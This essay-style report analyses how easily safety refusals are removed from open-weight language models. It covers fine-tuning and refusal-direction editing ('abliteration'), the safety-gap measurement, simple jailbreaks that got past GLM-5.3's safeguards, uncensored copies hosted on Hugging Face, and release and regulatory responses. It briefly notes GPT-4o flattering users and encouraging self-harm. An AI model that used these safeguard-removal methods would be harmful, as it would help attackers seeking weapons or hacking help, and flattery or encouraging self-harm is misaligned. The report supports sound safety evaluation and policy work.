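Li and colleagues tried to give the model a habit of checking its own text rather than an example to follow. In their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, a small classifier judges the safety of each passage of up to about 100 words in the pretraining data, and the researchers insert its verdict after the passage. If the verdict is unsafe, they also insert a marker that ends the text. Post-training uses the same format. The finished model regularly judges what it has just written and stops if the verdict is unsafe.

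They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on 100 billion tokens. When they supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the model complied 7.5 percent of the time, compared with 64.2 percent for a model with ordinary pretraining and safety training. It averaged 46.8 percent on six general benchmarks, compared with 47.6 percent for the ordinarily pretrained model.

The fine-tuning results depend on who controls the model. Li and colleagues first assumed that a company hosts the model and sells fine-tuning. The company mixes about 30 of its own post-training examples into each customer's data and starts every answer with the marker that opens a verdict. In this setup, harmful requests succeeded 0 percent of the time after fine-tuning on grade-school math and 7 percent after fine-tuning on harmful examples. With the ordinary model, they succeeded more than 75 percent of the time after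 the same harmful fine-tuning, even though similar examples from that model's own post-training were mixed into the data.

Pretraining contributed to this durability. When the researchers taught the habit only in post-training, it survived the math training but disappeared much sooner under harmful fine-tuning. Without the company's two measures, though, even the model that had learned the habit in pretraining became vulnerable, and harmful requests succeeded 20.75 percent of the time after math training and 79.5 percent after harmful training. A variant whose verdicts also included a short hint about the next passage did worse after math training, at 33.5 percent. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out both measures, so the 7 percent figure applies only while the developer controls how people train and run the model.

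## What weak links imply for open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight chat model can remove its refusals, usually for little money and with little loss of capability. Tests of the released version show how the model behaves for people who don't modify it. They are a poor guide to what it will do for someone who wants help with a weapon, because that person can use a modified version.

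This suggests that developers should decide whether to release a model's weights by assessing the most dangerous version that a plausible attacker could make. If an attacker can cheaply modify the model to comply with harmful requests, its refusals hardly limit what that attacker can do. This argument depends on the link between safety and capability being weak. If removing the refusals also ruined the model, testing the released version would give a much more accurate estimate of the risk.

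Most people never modify a model. Bengio and colleagues accept that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and worry mainly about highly motivated attackers. Refusals can still stop someone who asks for something dangerous on a whim, so the argument is strongest for harms that a few determined people could cause, such as a biological weapons attack.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) turn this argument into a measurement in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference between that capability with the safeguards removed and with them in place.

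Measuring it directly would take a set of realistic dangerous questions with answers checked by experts. The researchers know of no such set, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They use a product of two simpler measurements instead:

effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy on dangerous-knowledge questions × compliance rate

The accuracy comes from WMDP, the multiple-choice test that the TAR paper and *Deep Ignorance* also used. Its questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. To get an answer even when a model would have refused, the researchers take whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability. The compliance rate comes from 1,111 open-ended questions about biological, chemical and computer attacks, with the StrongREJECT evaluator judging whether each response complied.

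A hypothetical model answers 70 percent of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5 percent of harmful requests, so its score is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. After someone removes its refusals, it complies with 95 percent of harmful requests, and its score rises to 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. The safety gap is the difference, 0.63. The table compares this model with three other hypothetical ones.

| Invented model | Accuracy | Compliance, before → after removal | Score before | Score after | Safety gap |
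|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.70 | 0.05 → 0.95 | 0.035 | 0.665 | 0.630 |
| Stronger refusals | 0.70 | 0.01 → 0.95 | 0.007 | 0.665 | 0.658 |
| No refusals to begin with | 0.70 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0 |
| Less dangerous knowledge | 0.40 | 0.05 → 0.95 | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.360 |

The model with stronger refusals has the largest gap, although its modified version is exactly as dangerous as the first model's. The model without refusals has no gap. Of these four models, only the one with less knowledge is less dangerous after an attacker modifies it. So a small gap doesn't mean that a model is safe to release. The gap measures how far an ordinary test understates the danger, while the decision to release should depend on the score after refusals are removed.

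Dombrowski and colleagues measured how removing safeguards affected compliance and accuracy in five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They removed refusals by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. On all but the largest model, they also tried editing the refusal direction out of the weights. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5 percent of the requests about biological weapons, and the modified ones with up to 95 percent. Accuracy on biology questions rose with model size, from about 55 percent to about 85 percent, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it.

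The gap between the original and modified models therefore grew with size. Nearly all the original models scored below 0.05, so a developer who tested only those would have seen little difference between the smallest and the largest. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which complied much more often even before modification. The modified models became more dangerous as they got larger, because they had more knowledge and no longer refused. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters showed the same growth.

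The real growth is probably steeper than the product suggests. If the smallest and largest Llama both complied with 95 percent of requests, their scores would be about 0.52 and 0.81. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions, so 55 percent accuracy needn't reflect much knowledge of biology. It is much harder to reach 85 percent with such tricks.

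For any single model, however, the score may be too high. Multiplying the two numbers assumes that a model is as good at writing dangerous instructions as it is at choosing the right multiple-choice answer, and Dombrowski and colleagues concede that it may be worse at writing them. Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, a loss that didn't show up in multiple-choice accuracy. Larger models lost less. The weight edit left answer quality about the same, so an attacker could avoid most of the damage by using it instead.

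The score can also be too low, because it measures only what the model already knows. An attacker with suitable data could train the model on the dangerous subject.

### Testing modified versions before release

OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss this way before releasing it in August 2025. A team led by Wallace adversarially fine-tuned the model and described the results in a separate paper. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the modified versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. This result is more useful than a safety gap because it compares the modified model with a fixed level of danger.

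As with other failed attacks, the result covers only the methods and data the team tried. It's still better evidence than most failed attacks, since OpenAI presumably had more expertise and computing power than most people who might misuse the model. OpenAI also set the thresholds itself, so outsiders have to accept its judgment about how much capability is too much.

Few other developers have reported anything comparable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model with such a test. It reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families, released between January and October 2025 by developers including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The documentation for six of them mentioned selecting training data for safety, in anything from a sentence to a full section. None of the documentation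 mentioned training against tampering, releasing the model in stages or tracing modified copies. Developers may have run tests without reporting them, so the review shows only what they disclosed. It also ended too early to cover GLM-5.3, Mistral Large 4 or Amazon's Ergo.

Outsiders published tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, after its release. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an assessment of the model's hacking abilities on September 17, 2026. Anthropic published its own assessment twelve days later, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose release the company had restricted because of this ability (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). In simulated tests,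 simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Zhipu and keeps its weights private. A separate test produced the more important result for an open model. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions. Better refusals would have made the simple techniques less successful, but they wouldn't have changed this result unless they were also much more durable than other models' refusals.

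The capability that remains after such a modification is now considerable. On the public programming benchmark DeepSWE, Amazon (2026) reports scores of 77.9 percent for the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro and 74.2 percent for Ergo, compared with 71.3 percent for Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5. On Amazon's private programming tasks, the latest closed models outscored every open one, though Ergo beat the previous generation of closed models. Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 percent, Ergo 65.4, GLM-5.3 44.3 and Mistral Large 4 39.4. Both sets of tasks test ordinary work, but programming skill also helps with hacking.

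### Selection among copies

An attacker doesn't need to know how to remove a model's safeguards, because someone else may already have done it and shared the modified model. This makes it less reassuring that most people never remove safeguards themselves.

Suppose each attempt to remove a model's refusals has a 10 percent chance of succeeding without noticeable damage. If 20 people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. With 50 people, it is over 99 percent. Others can then download the successful copy and ignore the failures. Hossain and colleagues searched for the most effective attack settings in much the same way, and on a public platform many people can carry out that search without coordinating.

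Users mostly want capable models, so they tend to keep copies that work well. Whether safety behavior such as refusal survives this selection depends on its link to capability. If refusals and capability shared a mechanism, copies without refusals would work badly and attract few users. If the two merely co-occur, a preference for capable models doesn't favor copies that refuse. People who find refusals annoying will choose copies without them, and people who just want a good programming assistant may not notice the difference.

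Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", all terms for models without safeguards. Abliteration is a common name for removing the refusal direction. The creator of one modified version of GLM-5.3 claims that the model refuses only 7.5 percent of harmful requests.

A count of models doesn't measure use or harm. One popular model could matter more than thousands that nobody downloads, and some of the 6,500 may be the same model in different sizes or file formats. Uploaders choose the tags, so a tag doesn't prove that the refusals are gone. The count also misses models that lost their refusals by accident during ordinary customization, since nobody would have tagged those. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) put the number of text-generation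 models on Hugging Face at more than 200,000 a year earlier, so the tagged models are probably at most a few percent of the total.

Evidence of harm is harder to find. On October 6, 2026, more than a month after Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. According to Blanco, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of a known attack counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time and attackers rarely disclose their tools. When a model runs on an attacker's own computer, no company has records of what it did.

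### What developers, hosts and regulators can do

Policy responses act at different points between training a model and misusing it. Developers can test modified versions of a model before release, which doesn't prevent misuse by itself but gives them a better basis for deciding about release. Such testing is also fairly practical. Dombrowski and colleagues' software can remove safeguards from models with up to about 300 billion parameters using eight high-end graphics processors, though they had to write separate code for the 405-billion-parameter Llama. Choosing which attacks to include is harder, because a model can withstand some and fail against others.

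In a staged release, the developer gives access to progressively larger groups and watches for problems before publishing the weights. One possible stage is a fine-tuning service. *Open Technical Problems* points out that a developer using one this way would usually leave customers' data unrestricted, to see how people would misuse the model once they had the weights. Another option is to keep some of the model's layers on the developer's servers, so that nobody else can run the whole model. Researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers, and sending data back and forth makes the model slower.

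The last stage is as irreversible as any other release, so staging helps only if the developer is willing to stop before it. Staging can also give defenders time. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview about five months before it published its analysis of GLM-5.3. According to Fasano and colleagues, security teams with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Defenders could fix many of these before attackers had a similar model, though this advantage ends once an open model catches up.

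As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when to release model weights, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. To make these decisions more systematic, they propose a tiered approach in which developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. This approach would be hard to apply if it counted refusals as mitigation, because the evidence that refusals work would come from the developer's version of the model, and attackers could use a fine-tuned version instead.

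Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data reduces the accuracy in the safety-gap formula, whereas refusals reduce only the compliance rate. That makes filtering a better fit for open weights, and it has outlasted other defenses in some tests. But Wallace and colleagues found that the filtering they applied to gpt-oss was ineffective, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The same review describes it as an open question whether filtering can limit skills closely tied to useful ones. Hacking is one example, because people who defend software need to know how others attack it.

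Websites that host models can remove modified copies. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another version by the same creator also lacked safeguards but had a less explicit name, and it remained available. Stokel-Walker asked why the company had removed one version and not others, but got no answer.

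The policy depends on what a model is designed for, but removing a model's refusals leaves no evidence of that purpose. A criminal and a security researcher can both use the same file. Enforcement is also inconsistent for tools whose purpose is clearer. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's finding that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman when plainly asked.

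Removing copies may still be worthwhile. Bengio and colleagues call it a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find copies elsewhere. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert interviewed by Stokel-Walker, similarly says determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he treats the mass distribution of models without safeguards as a separate matter. Hosting rules work against selection among copies by making the successful ones harder to find. Enforcing these rules at scale would require better ways to trace a model's origin. Current watermarks, hidden signals that identify a model or its output, can disappear after fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model.

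Regulators have to decide who is responsible for a modified model. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat someone who modifies such a model as a provider if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. As a result, a hospital that adapts a model to its own records does not take on the duties of a large AI company.

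Removing safeguards falls far below this threshold. Suppose a developer pretrained a model on 15 trillion tokens. Since each token takes about the same computation in fine-tuning as in pretraining, a modifier would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to become a provider. Five passes through 100 harmful examples of 500 tokens each use 250,000 tokens, 20 million times fewer. Even O'Brien and colleagues' long attack on filtered models used less than 0.1% as many tokens as pretraining. Editing out the refusal direction requires no training.

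Computing power is a reasonable measure of how much someone has invested in a model, but when links are weak, it is a poor measure of how much the model's behavior has changed. A rule based on behavior would cover more dangerous modifications, but someone would have to test thousands of uploads, and the rule would also apply to people who had weakened a model's safety by accident. Many uploaders are anonymous or live outside the EU, so rules based on either computing power or behavior would be hard to enforce against them.

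That leaves most of the responsibility with the original developer, whose decision comes before any copies exist. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI reflects a similar view. Özcan and colleagues note that it acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release, and instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model. Developers can also forbid misuse in a license, but such terms are hard to enforce. Meta's license prohibited military use of its Llama models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

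### The case for open weights

None of this shows that developers should keep their weights private. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most universities, small companies and poorer countries can take part only if someone releases a model. They can adapt an open model to a language that large companies neglect, or run it on their own computers to avoid sending medical or legal records to another company. The economic value of open models is hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues find few studies of it, but infer from estimates for open-source software and open science that it may be large.

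Open weights also help safety research. To study where refusals sit in a network, how fine-tuning breaks them and which defenses fail, researchers had to read and change the weights, so most of these experiments used Llama, Qwen and other open models. Without open models, the public would know much less about how weak the links between safety and capability are, and would have to rely more on what companies chose to reveal about their own products.

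Even models without refusals have legitimate uses. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more. He attributes most of the demand to legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the same article. Weidmann has a stake in the matter, but Woodward agrees that security professionals can use such models to investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction made these edits possible, is torn and would like something between full control by developers and the removal of almost every restriction.

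Defenders of openness also argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that from existing models and other technologies. This is a serious objection to using the safety gap alone. In the illustrative example, the modified model scored 0.665. If attackers can already download a model that scores 0.60 without its refusals, the new release adds only 0.065 to what they can do, and the gap of 0.63 greatly exaggerates its effect. The modified version of the new model should therefore be compared with the modified versions of the old ones.

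Marginal risk has its own weakness because small increases add up. If each of ten successive releases raises the risk by 5 percent, every developer can call its own contribution minor, yet the total rises by 63 percent. Bengio and colleagues warn about this accumulation and consider marginal risk difficult to estimate, since it depends on what people do with a model after release. Marginal risk is a good way to decide who is responsible for an increase, but someone still has to track total risk.

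Another reply is that private weights don't guarantee safety either. In 2023, researchers removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A company can screen its customers' training data, but nobody has found a reliable way to detect disguised harmful data. If a service lets such data through, its customers can remove a model's safety behavior and keep its capability almost as easily as people who have the weights.

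The company can still cut off a customer, add filters outside the model that the customer can't switch off, or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with the larger version of gpt-oss, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

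Keeping weights private also works only as long as nobody steals them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but they report that some AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A thief could remove the refusals from a stolen model as easily as from a downloaded one. Developers of closed models therefore also have reason to find out what their models can do without refusals.
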